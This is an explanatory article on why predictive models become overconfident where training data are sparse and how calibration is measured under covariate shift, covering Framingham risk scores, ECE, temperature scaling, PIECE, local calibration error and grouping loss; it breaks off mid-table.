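# Why models are overconfident where training data are sparse, and how to calibrate them under covariate shift

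## Calibration, covariate shift and sparse data

Many predictive models attach a probability to each answer, such as a 92% chance that a scan shows a tumour or a 6% chance that a patient will have a heart attack within ten years. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. A model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for particular kinds of case, especially those that resemble few of its training examples. This error may go unnoticed until someone uses the model on a population with more of those cases. Statisticians call this change in the mix of cases covariate shift.

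The Framingham risk score, a widely used set of equations for estimating a patient's chance of coronary heart disease, is a simple example. Its equations come from 5,345 people aged 30 to 74, with a mean age of 49, whom doctors examined in the early 1970s. *Framingham Risk Score and Alternatives for Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease* (Rodondi, Locatelli and colleagues, 2012) applied the score to 2,193 Americans who were in their seventies in 1997–98 and had no known cardiovascular disease, and followed them for about eight years. The score underestimated the women's risk by 51% and the men's by 8%. About 11% of the women had a coronary event within seven and a half years, where the score implied nearer 5%. The score therefore implied roughly 95% confidence that a woman would stay free of the disease, when 89% did.

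Other risk scores err in the opposite direction for old people. Colantonio and Bittner (2025), in *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in Older Adults*, report that most models in current guidelines were built without the very old. Two of the best known, the American Pooled Cohort Equations and the British QRISK3, overestimate risk from about the age of 75. One reason is that many of the models ignore how often old people die of something else first. *Major Limitations of Cardiovascular Risk Scores* reports that scores usually overestimate risk in the old and underestimate it in the young, and attributes this to source cohorts in which both groups were a minority. So sparse data make an error likely but don't determine whether the model will overestimate or underestimate risk.

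### Stated confidence and observed frequency

A classifier picks one of several classes. Its confidence is normally the probability it assigns to the class it picks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a classifier makes a hundred predictions with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. It is overconfident at that level if only seventy are right, and underconfident if ninety are. The same classifier can be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. Calibration applies to groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong and has no frequency to compare with its confidence.

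A regressor predicts a number, such as tomorrow's sales, and expresses its uncertainty as an interval or a whole distribution. For Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, calibration here means that a 90% interval contains the outcome about 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The share of outcomes that the intervals really contain is their coverage. A regressor whose 90% intervals have 70% coverage is overconfident, because its intervals are too narrow. (Conformal prediction, a later subject, builds intervals with a guarantee on average coverage.)

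The usual summary number for classifiers is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented predictions and three bins.

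| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from overconfidence in the top bin. The absolute value stops underconfidence in one bin from cancelling overconfidence in another, but errors can still cancel within a bin. Predictions with the same confidence share a bin however different their inputs are, so the ECE can miss much of the miscalibration where data are sparse.

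### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a forecaster who ignores the inputs and always predicts the event's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. They therefore also want forecasts to be sharp, with probabilities near 0 or 1 and intervals as narrow as calibration allows.

Accuracy is a separate property that measures only whether the chosen class was right. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet.

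Doctors often care more about a model's ability to rank patients by risk, called discrimination. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Adding ten percentage points to every patient's risk would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a similar result for a model of a treatment-resistant thyroid cancer. The model's AUC stayed close to 0.90 on patients from an outside site, but only about 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. A good AUC at a new hospital is therefore no evidence that the model's probabilities are accurate there.

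### Logits, softmax and temperature scaling

Most of the classifiers in the research on this subject are neural networks. A network turns its input, step by step, into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and inputs that the network treats as similar tend to have feature vectors close together. From the feature vector, a final layer computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

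probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Logits of 3, 1 and 0, for instance, give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%.

If those probabilities are too high or too low overall, a simple fix is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits above become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predictions and the accuracy do too. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property in general. They also trace the idea to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox.

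T is chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(probability given to the true class), so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Fitting a single number leaves little room for overfitting, but Mattei and Loureiro note that if the classifier makes no mistakes on a small calibration set, the best-fitting temperature goes to zero and every prediction becomes a certainty. In 2017 experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

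Temperature scaling works impressively well for a method with one parameter, but Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, calibration and test examples all come from the same distribution. The method also uses the same temperature T for every input, so two inputs with identical logits get identical confidence, even if one has thousands of training examples near it and the other has none.

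### Covariate shift

A covariate is an input variable. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between training and use, while the distribution of outcomes for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in age and background, but where the same symptoms indicate the same diseases.

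What measures the shift at a particular input x is the likelihood ratio:

w(x) = (density of x in use) / (density of x in training).

A ratio of 5 means that inputs like x are five times as common in use as in training. The ratio is also called the density ratio or the importance weight. The second name comes from the standard correction, which gives each training example the weight w(x) so that the old data resemble the new population. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* credits this correction to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Where the ratio is large, a few examples receive most of the weight, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that the results can then be unstable.

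A change in P(Y|X) is a different problem from covariate shift, and a worse one for the methods in this field, because it can be detected only from outcomes. Suppose two hospitals have the same distribution of patients, but a new drug has halved the risk in one of them. Any quantity computed from the inputs alone, such as a density or the distance to the nearest training example, is the same in both, so it cannot be used to tell that the model is now wrong in one. Old risk scores can have this kind of error. *Major Limitations of Cardiovascular Risk Scores* criticises SCORE, a European score, for relying on data over two decades old although cardiovascular mortality has since fallen. In an Australian cohort, SCORE predicted 666 cardiovascular deaths over ten years, but no more than 485 occurred.

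It can be hard to tell covariate shift from a change in P(Y|X). The Framingham equations mostly raise the risk with total cholesterol, yet Rodondi and colleagues found no association between total cholesterol and coronary events in their older cohort. This looks like a change in P(Y|X), but it could also be covariate shift. Age is among the inputs, so if cholesterol has always mattered less after 70, P(Y|X) is unchanged and the error comes from applying a pattern found in middle-aged people to older ones. But about 25 years passed between the two sets of examinations, and treatment may have changed the risk of people with identical measurements. Both probably contributed to the Framingham failure, and the cohort data cannot separate them.

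### Sparse regions, edges and extrapolation

"Few training examples nearby" covers three situations, and they differ in how much the data can still tell.

A sparse region can lie well within the range of the training data. In the Framingham data, a 35-year-old with diabetes, severe hypertension and very high HDL cholesterol is rare, even though each value alone is within range. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls such regions holes in the training set. The model can interpolate between examples on several sides of a hole, which works well if the outcome varies smoothly. The likelihood ratio may be large here, but it is finite, and there are at least a few examples to reweight.

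A point at the edge of the data has training examples on one side only. A woman of 73 has many younger neighbours in the Framingham sample and almost no older ones, so the data would contain little evidence of a trend that bends at 70. The likelihood ratio can also grow without limit towards an edge, because the training density in its denominator falls to zero.

A model has to extrapolate when it makes predictions outside the range of its training data. In the cohort of Rodondi and colleagues, 587 of the 2,193 participants (27%) were 76 or older at the start, but the Framingham sample contained nobody over 74. For these participants the likelihood ratio has a zero in its denominator, and weighting can't help because there are no examples to weight. The model's predictions for them depend on the form of its equations. A straight line fitted to a relation that is truly straight will be right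 far outside the data, so Valdenegro-Toro's description of extrapolation as "basically guessing" is slightly too strong. But the training data can't show whether the relation stays straight beyond their range, and a sensible statement of confidence would reflect that uncertainty.

In practice, these cases are not sharply separated. One can draw the region that the data cover when there are two inputs, but with hundreds, nearly every new data point is unusual in some respect, and whether it counts as inside the region depends on how one measures distance.

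### Noise uncertainty and model uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Noise (aleatoric) uncertainty arises when outcomes vary even for identical inputs. For example, two patients with the same measurements can fare differently, and more data on those measurements will not change that. Model (epistemic) uncertainty arises when the training data do not determine the right prediction, and more data reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) treats scarce data as a problem of model uncertainty.

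A small calculation shows why model uncertainty should grow where examples are few. Suppose that a model predicts the outcome at some point by averaging n nearby training outcomes, which share the same true mean and have independent noise of variance σ². The squared error on a new outcome is then, on average,

σ² + σ²/n.

The σ² term is noise uncertainty and does not depend on n, the number of neighbours. The σ²/n term is model uncertainty. It adds 1% to the noise variance with 100 neighbours and 50% with 2. Uncertainty in a sparse region is usually even greater, because the neighbours are also further away and the true mean may have changed over that distance.

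The softmax formula doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. A confidence of 50% between two classes may mean that strong evidence shows the outcome is a coin toss, or that there is hardly any evidence. One way to separate the two is to train an ensemble, which is several models for the same task, and see whether they disagree. Simeone and Romano describe a standard measure of this disagreement, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures spread and equals 1 bit for a fifty-fifty choice. If two models both give 50%, the result is 1 − 1 = 0, and all the uncertainty is noise. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is again 50%, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The result is 0.92 bits, so nearly all the uncertainty is model uncertainty. Simeone and Romano add that the measure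 is meaningful only if the models' assumptions are sound. Models that share a wrong assumption can agree and all be wrong.

### How a shift exposes a hidden error

Suppose a classifier assigns 87% confidence to every prediction but is right 90% of the time in dense regions and 60% of the time in sparse ones. If 10% of the cases in both the training and calibration sets come from sparse regions, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. This equals its confidence, so its ECE is zero, even though it is overconfident by 27 points in sparse regions. It is also underconfident by 3 points in dense regions, which contain nine times as many cases, and the two errors cancel because all the predictions fall in a single bin.

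Now let the mix of cases change, with nothing else altered.

| Share of sparse cases | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 87% | 0 points |
| 50% | 75% | 87% | 12 points |
| 100% | 60% | 87% | 27 points |

This is pure covariate shift because the classifier is still right 90% of the time in dense regions and 60% in sparse ones. It was already overconfident in sparse regions, and the shift gives those cases more weight. The numbers are invented, and a real classifier's confidence varies from case to case, but overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel within each confidence bin, and measurements on real models do show overconfidence where data are sparse.

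Weighting the old results by the likelihood ratio gives the accuracy on the new mix without new labels. When the sparse share rises from 10% to 50%, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for sparse cases and 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, for dense ones. The weighted accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.56 × 90% + 0.1 × 5 × 60% = 75%. Lowering the stated confidence to 75% everywhere would calibrate the classifier for the new mix, but it would be 15 points underconfident on every dense case and 15 points overconfident on every sparse one, and the next change of mix would make it miscalibrated again. To be calibrated for any mix, the confidence has to depend on where the input lies, with 90% in dense regions and 60% in sparse ones.

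Rodondi and colleagues found the same limit with the Framingham score. They recalibrated it using the older cohort's average risk factors and overall event rate, but kept the weights of the individual risk factors. The predictions improved, especially for women, and the ranking of patients within each sex did not change. But among people with above-median predicted risk, the recalibrated score now overestimated risk by a factor of 1.4 for women and 1.3 for men.

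## Measuring calibration where data are sparse

Errors can cancel in an average, as they did in the recalibrated Framingham score, so one has to compute the error separately where data are sparse. Several methods do this, but all need labelled test cases from the sparse regions, and such cases are usually scarce too.

### Errors that cancel

*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example of this cancellation. A classifier is right 50% of the time in a sparse region and 90% in a dense one. Each region holds half of the cases, and the classifier's confidence is always 0.7. The ECE is zero, although the confidence is off by 20 points in both regions.

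Their alternative, the proximity-informed expected calibration error or PIECE, takes the gap within each group before averaging. Let Y be the true class, Ŷ the predicted class, P̂ the confidence and D the proximity, a score that is high when an input's nearest neighbours are close. Then

PIECE = average over P̂ and D of | P(Ŷ = Y given P̂ and D) − P̂ |

The ECE has the same form without D. In the example, PIECE is 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.2. To compute PIECE on real data, Xiong and colleagues sort the test cases into 15 equal-size confidence bins and split each into 10 equal-size proximity bins. They then average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the 150 resulting bins.

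PIECE is never smaller than the ECE. At each confidence level, the overall gap is the weighted average of the gaps in the proximity groups. The ECE takes the absolute value of this average, so overconfidence in one group can offset underconfidence in another. PIECE avoids this by taking the absolute value of each group's gap before averaging. The two are equal only if no confidence level has both overconfident and underconfident groups.

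*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that this inequality holds for any grouping variable, not just proximity. Grouping images by file size would also give a number at least as large as the ECE. A PIECE above the ECE is therefore weak evidence that density matters. Better evidence would be a gap between confidence and accuracy that changes steadily with proximity, or a PIECE well above its value after shuffling the proximity scores within each confidence bin.

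### The study of 504 image classifiers

Xiong and colleagues looked for such a pattern in 504 publicly available classifiers trained on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, they took the feature vector from the network's last layer before the logits and found its 10 nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance in a held-out validation set. The image's proximity is exp(−mean distance to these neighbours), so it is close to 0 for an isolated image and close to 1 for one with very near neighbours. Training images would also have worked, but the validation images are already available during recalibration. The two sets come from the same distribution, so a region that is sparse in one is normally sparse in the other.

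Accuracy and confidence both fall as proximity falls, so comparing isolated and crowded images directly would be misleading. To test whether accuracy falls further than confidence, Xiong and colleagues matched images on confidence. They split the images into five equal groups by proximity and kept the highest and lowest. They drew 10,000 images from the high-proximity group and matched each to a low-proximity image with similar confidence, then did the same in the other direction, discarding any pair whose confidences differed by more than 0.05. The bias index is the accuracy on the matched high-proximity images minus the accuracy on the matched low-proximity images. An index of 0.05 would mean that, at the same confidence, the classifier is right five percentage points less often on isolated images.

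The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in over 80% of the models. Even if none of the 504 models were biased, about 25 would show a significant difference by chance, so Xiong and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. At the corrected threshold of about 0.0001, the difference was still significant in 72% of the models.

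More accurate models tended to have a larger bias index. The index was also larger for transformers, which let every part of an image influence how every other part is processed, than for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. Accuracy may explain part of this difference, since many of the convolutional networks were older and less accurate, but Xiong and colleagues report that the difference also held among the more accurate models. Temperature scaling, which uses a single temperature for all images, barely changed the index.

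They also found that the gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on validation images was 31.67 percentage points at low proximity and 0.6 points at high proximity. This makes overfitting a plausible source of the overconfidence.

The study is good evidence that the bias is common, but its percentages don't measure how large it is. With up to 20,000 matched images in each group and an accuracy around 80%, a difference of less than one percentage point would be statistically significant. The matching is also approximate. Isolated images tend to have lower confidence, so a difference of a few hundredths in confidence between matched images could by itself produce a small accuracy gap, although Xiong and colleagues report similar average confidences after matching.

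### Calibration error around a single input

PIECE groups cases by how sparse their surroundings are and ignores where they lie. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.7 in two sparse regions of equal size that are far apart, but its accuracy is 50% in one and 90% in the other. Both regions fall into the same proximity bin, and their errors cancel again. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026) make this objection to density-based methods in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*.

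The local calibration error, or LCE, avoids the problem by averaging over neighbours. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, define it at an input x as

LCE(x) = | Σ k(x, xᵢ) × (confidenceᵢ − correctᵢ) | / Σ k(x, xᵢ)

where the sums run over the test cases in the same confidence bin as x, and correctᵢ is 1 if the prediction for case i was right and 0 if it was wrong. The kernel k is a weight that equals 1 when two feature vectors coincide and shrinks as they move apart. Luo and colleagues use

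k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖₁ / (dγ)).

Here φ(x) is the feature vector, d is its number of dimensions, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences across those dimensions. The bandwidth γ sets how fast the weight shrinks.

In a small example, three test cases near x all have confidence 0.8. The nearest has weight 1 and a wrong prediction, and the other two have weight 0.5 and correct predictions. The LCE is (1 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. With a very large bandwidth, all three weights approach 1 and the LCE drops to 0.13, the ordinary gap between confidence and accuracy for the three cases. With a very small bandwidth, only the nearest case counts and the LCE rises to 0.8. The LCE therefore depends on the bandwidth as well as on the classifier and dataset. Luo and colleagues plotted the largest LCE over all inputs against γ and picked a γ between the two extremes.

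They applied the measure to a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet. In its best-calibrated confidence bin, the ordinary gap was 0.0061, but the average LCE was 0.0411, almost seven times as large. The model was evidently overconfident in some parts of the feature space and underconfident in others. In the worst-calibrated bin, the ordinary gap was 0.0746 and the average LCE was 0.0629. Unlike PIECE, the average LCE can be smaller than the ordinary gap, because the neighbourhoods overlap and some cases count more than others.

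Luo and colleagues check only the probability of the predicted class. Barbera and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for, say, a classifier of cancer stages, which could be right about its top choice as often as it should be and still give poor probabilities for rare transitional states. Their multiclass version compares whole probability vectors:

LCE = (1/C) × average over i of ‖ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) × (p̂ⱼ − yⱼ) / Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ‖₁

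C is the number of classes, p̂ⱼ the vector of predicted probabilities for case j, and yⱼ a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The inner sums again cover the cases in the same bin as xᵢ. They call a classifier locally calibrated if its probability vector at every input is within a tolerance ε of the kernel-weighted class frequencies around that input. They prove that, with enough data, this also limits the calibration error of the whole probability vector. But the definition depends on the bandwidth γ, so a classifier can meet it at one value and fail at a smaller one.

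### Grouping loss and multicalibration

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the same problem without choosing proximity in advance. When squared error is the yardstick, their grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that have the same confidence. The expected squared error of a confidence score then has three parts:

squared error = calibration loss + grouping loss + noise.

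In the 0.5/0.9/0.7 example, the calibration loss is zero. Each true probability lies 0.2 from the mean, so the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The noise is the average of 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.17, so the total loss is 0.21. Recalibration that only replaces each confidence level with a new one does not change the grouping loss, because cases that shared a confidence before still share one afterwards.

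The true probabilities are unknown, so one can estimate only part of the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decision tree to divide the cases at each confidence level into regions of feature space, compare the accuracies of the regions, and subtract the variation expected by chance. The result is a lower bound because it omits variation within each region.

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated in every subgroup in a specified collection. Barbera and colleagues note that work on it mostly concerns subgroups with a plain meaning, such as users over 18, whereas local calibration uses neighbourhoods in a feature space whose dimensions have no plain meaning. A model with a PIECE of zero would satisfy a weak form of multicalibration in which the subgroups are the proximity bins.

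### Evidence from other models

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 vision networks trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but a substantial amount in most of the networks on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object as paintings, toys or origami. One network, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on average after isotonic recalibration, which fits a rising curve from the model's confidence to its observed accuracy. Yet it was still strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. BART, a text classifier, showed the same pattern, with no detectable grouping loss on the topics it had trained on but clear grouping loss on new topics.

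This seems to conflict with the study of 504 models, which found bias on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The two results are compatible if the bias is small on familiar images and the larger errors appear after a shift. Grouping loss squares the deviations, so errors of three percentage points in either direction contribute only 0.0009, which a lower bound on the loss could easily miss. Matching thousands of images from the two extremes of proximity is a more sensitive test.

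*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the ECE of older vision networks rose under shift, while that of current-generation networks was lower under shift than on familiar images. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts. So it is no longer safe to assume that a vision model is overconfident overall on unfamiliar images. But the paper reports overall errors, without breaking them down by proximity. If a model is underconfident on familiar images and drifts towards overconfidence on harder ones, its confidence first moves closer to its accuracy, which lowers its ECE. The current-generation models did drift slightly towards overconfidence.

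Language models are harder to examine because their developers rarely release the training text, and PIECE requires access to feature vectors (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). Researchers use a person's fame as a stand-in for the density of training data about them. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by the consistency of repeated answers. Confidence was close to accuracy overall, but less so for people to whom few Wikipedia pages link. The differences by nationality were larger, with satisfactory calibration for Americans and French people and very poor calibration for almost all Indians and Chinese. The estimated grouping loss was only 0.0021, equivalent to a typical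 deviation of about five percentage points, but this is also a lower bound.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, show that the fame of the answer matters as well as that of the subject. They asked six language models about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Depending on the topic, roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more famous than the right ones. On films and songs, the models were generally more confident in a wrong answer if Wikipedia documents often mentioned it together with the subject. A model can therefore be confident when it wrongly names a well-known singer as the performer of an obscure song. But ChatGPT's wrong answers about films were typically more obscure than the true directors, with a median of 5 links to Wikipedia's language editions against 21. Its wrong answers about basketball players'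 birthplaces were typically more famous than the right ones, with a median of 186 links against 75. All the language models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effects may well have changed.

There is less evidence on tabular data. Luo and colleagues tested which overall score best tracked the worst calibration error in any racial group. They used two American datasets, one on crime in 500 test neighbourhoods and one on reoffending by 1,000 test defendants. The largest LCE had correlations of 0.64 and 0.57 with the worst group error, compared with 0.10 and 0.01 for the ECE. This suggests that local errors can expose failures in groups that nobody specified in advance. However, both the largest LCE and the worst group error are maxima over small samples, and shared noise could account for some of the correlation.

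### Coverage against distance

For a regressor, the corresponding check is to plot coverage against distance from the training data. One sorts the test cases by distance to their nearest training examples, divides them into groups and computes the coverage in each. Here is an invented example for 90% intervals.

| Distance from training data | Share of test cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 50% | 95% |
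| Middle | 40% | 90% |
| Farthest | 10% | 65% |

The average coverage is exactly 90%, because intervals that are too wide near the data make up for intervals that are too narrow far away. If a shift changes the shares to 20%, 30% and 50%, the average drops to 78.5%, even though the coverage in each row stays the same.

A well-calibrated regressor would give a flat line at 90%. Plotting the average interval width on the same axis helps explain a drop in coverage. If coverage falls while the width stays constant, the intervals don't respond to distance, and if it falls even though the width grows, they respond too weakly. Counting misses above and below the interval separately shows whether the prediction is biased. If nearly all the outcomes in the farthest group lie above the interval, it is, and the main fault is the shape of the fitted curve rather than the width of the interval.

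The plot shows coverage for groups of cases, so a flat line doesn't establish 90% coverage at each input. Cases at the same distance from the data can lie in different directions, so the cancellation that affects PIECE can occur here too.

### How many labels a sparse region needs

All these measures compare stated confidence with observed accuracy, and the estimate of accuracy is only as good as the number of labels behind it. For an accuracy a and n independent labels, the 95% margin of error is about

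1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

With a = 0.7 and n = 50, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.21/50) = 0.127, or about 13 points. With 500 labels it is about 4 points. So overconfidence of 10 points, which would matter in most applications, is hard to detect with 50 labels but easy to detect with 500.

If sparse cases make up 2% of the population, a random test set needs 2,500 cases to include 50 of them and 25,000 to include 500. Selecting sparse cases deliberately requires fewer labels. Measuring an input's distance from the training data requires no labels, so one can find the isolated inputs first and then concentrate labelling on them. Any overall average must then weight the cases by their true shares of the population.

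Scarce labels also bias the estimated error upwards. A sample from a perfectly calibrated group will show an accuracy somewhat above or below the stated confidence, and taking the absolute value turns both kinds of deviation into apparent miscalibration. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding. If the estimated gap has standard error σ, a perfectly calibrated group will show an average absolute gap of σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ, which they call the noise floor. The table gives σ and the noise floor for an accuracy of 0.7.

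| Labels | 95% margin | Average apparent gap with perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 500 | 4.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 5,000 | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |

Sadatsafavi and colleagues demonstrated the effect on data from a large trial of heart-attack patients. They fitted models of 30-day mortality to 8,830 patients and tested them on samples of different sizes from the remaining 32,000. For the same models and population, the average absolute calibration error was 13.0 per thousand with 500 test patients and 4.4 per thousand with all 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored 12.0 with 500 patients. Their most effective correction shrinks the estimated error curve until the shrunken curve plus noise would produce the observed average. It reduced the 13.0 to 6.7, still above the 3.9 it gave on the full sample. As they point out, a small subgroup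 will tend to look worse calibrated than an equally well calibrated large one. A sparse region will likewise tend to look worse calibrated than an equally well calibrated dense one.

Wide bins contain many labels but mix cases whose errors can cancel, which makes the estimate of calibration error too low. Narrow bins reduce this cancellation but contain few labels, so folding makes the estimate too high. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that wide confidence bins instead inflate the estimate of grouping loss, because cases with different confidences naturally have different true probabilities. They recommend about 15 confidence bins, with regions of around a dozen cases each and a correction for noise.

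Choosing a kernel's bandwidth involves the same compromise. Barbera and colleagues give the effective number of neighbours as 1/Σwⱼ², where wⱼ is neighbour j's share of the total weight. Ten neighbours with equal weights count as ten, but if one of them has 90% of the weight, they count as only 1.2. A small bandwidth produces such lopsided weights wherever neighbours are few, and a large one brings in distant cases on which the model's accuracy may differ. Using a fixed number of neighbours keeps the noise steady, but the neighbourhood must then extend further in sparse regions. Luo and colleagues prove that a sample size proportional to 1/α⁴ is enough for a reliable LCE at every input, where α is a lower bound on the average kernel weight around any input, so halving the weight in the emptiest neighbourhood raises this sample size sixteenfold. The largest LCE is especially vulnerable to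 noise, because it tends to occur at an input with few neighbours and an unlucky set of labels.

Published PIECE values need the same caution. Xiong and colleagues evaluated ImageNet classifiers on 25,000 images, or about 167 for each of the 150 cells. In a cell with 90% accuracy, chance alone gives an average gap of 1.9 points. After isotonic recalibration, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.0 points and a PIECE of 2.0, so most of the difference could be noise. Their result for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 drawings, is much more convincing. They recalibrated a large vision transformer on photographs and tested it on the drawings. The ECE was 0.28 points, but the PIECE was 4.24. With about 333 drawings in each cell, noise would account for at most 2.2 points.

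## Why few nearby training examples make a model too sure

The overconfidence that Xiong and colleagues found on isolated images has a simple statistical cause. What a model learns depends on which examples happened to be in its training set, and this dependence is strongest where examples are few. Most models don't account for it and compute their confidence as if their best fit were exact. This makes them overconfident even when their form is right, and ordinary training tends to make the overconfidence worse.

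### A cell with three labels

Suppose a classifier divides the input space into small cells. In each cell, it predicts the majority class among the training labels, and its confidence is that class's share of those labels. Suppose also that some cells have three training labels each and a true class A rate of 0.7.

All three labels agree in 37% of such cells (0.7³ + 0.3³), where the classifier's confidence is 100%. In the other 63%, two labels agree and the confidence is 67%. The average confidence is 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.79. The majority class is A in 78% of the cells, where the prediction is right 70% of the time, and B in the other 22%, where it is right 30% of the time. The accuracy is 0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.3 = 0.61, so the classifier is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

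A classifier that used the true rate would have confidence and accuracy both equal to 0.70. With three labels, confidence is 9 points higher and accuracy 9 points lower, because the classifier uses the same labels to choose the class and to estimate its rate. The observed share of class A is right on average, but the classifier reports the larger share, which sometimes belongs to the wrong class. Both effects shrink as the number of labels grows.

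| Labels in the cell | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence with two imaginary labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last column applies a correction that goes back to Laplace, which adds one imaginary example of each class before computing the share. Three matching labels then give a confidence of 4/5 instead of 1, and a two-to-one split gives 3/5 instead of 2/3. The average confidence falls to 0.67, which is much closer to the accuracy but still 6 points above it.

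The correction is the simplest case of Bayesian averaging, and it is exactly calibrated if the true rates of the cells are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average true rate of the majority class is then 4/5 among cells with three matching labels and 3/5 among those with a two-to-one split. This calibration holds only on average over all the cells. In cells with a true rate of 0.5, the corrected confidence averages 0.65 and the accuracy is 0.50, while in cells with a rate of 0.9, the confidence averages 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.88. If most of the sparse cells in a real problem have rates near 0.5, the assumed spread is wrong and the classifier remains overconfident.

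### A line through twenty points

In regression one can compute the effect of sparse data exactly for a straight line. Suppose that the true relation is a line plus normal noise with a known standard deviation σ, and that one fits a line to n points by least squares. The error on a new outcome at x then has variance

σ²(1 + h(x)), where h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Statisticians call h(x) the leverage. Its 1/n term comes from error in the height of the line, and its other term comes from error in the slope, which matters more the further x is from the mean x̄ of the training inputs. An interval of ±1.96σ around the fitted line omits h(x), so its coverage is always below the 95% it would have if the line were exact.

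The table uses 20 points spaced evenly over [−1, 1], at −0.95, −0.85 and so on up to 0.95. The third column gives the coverage of ±1.96σ when the true relation is linear. In the last two columns, the true relation also includes a small quadratic term, 0.2σx² or 0.5σx², which the line misses.

| x | Leverage | Coverage, true line | Coverage, curve of 0.2σx² | Coverage, curve of 0.5σx² |
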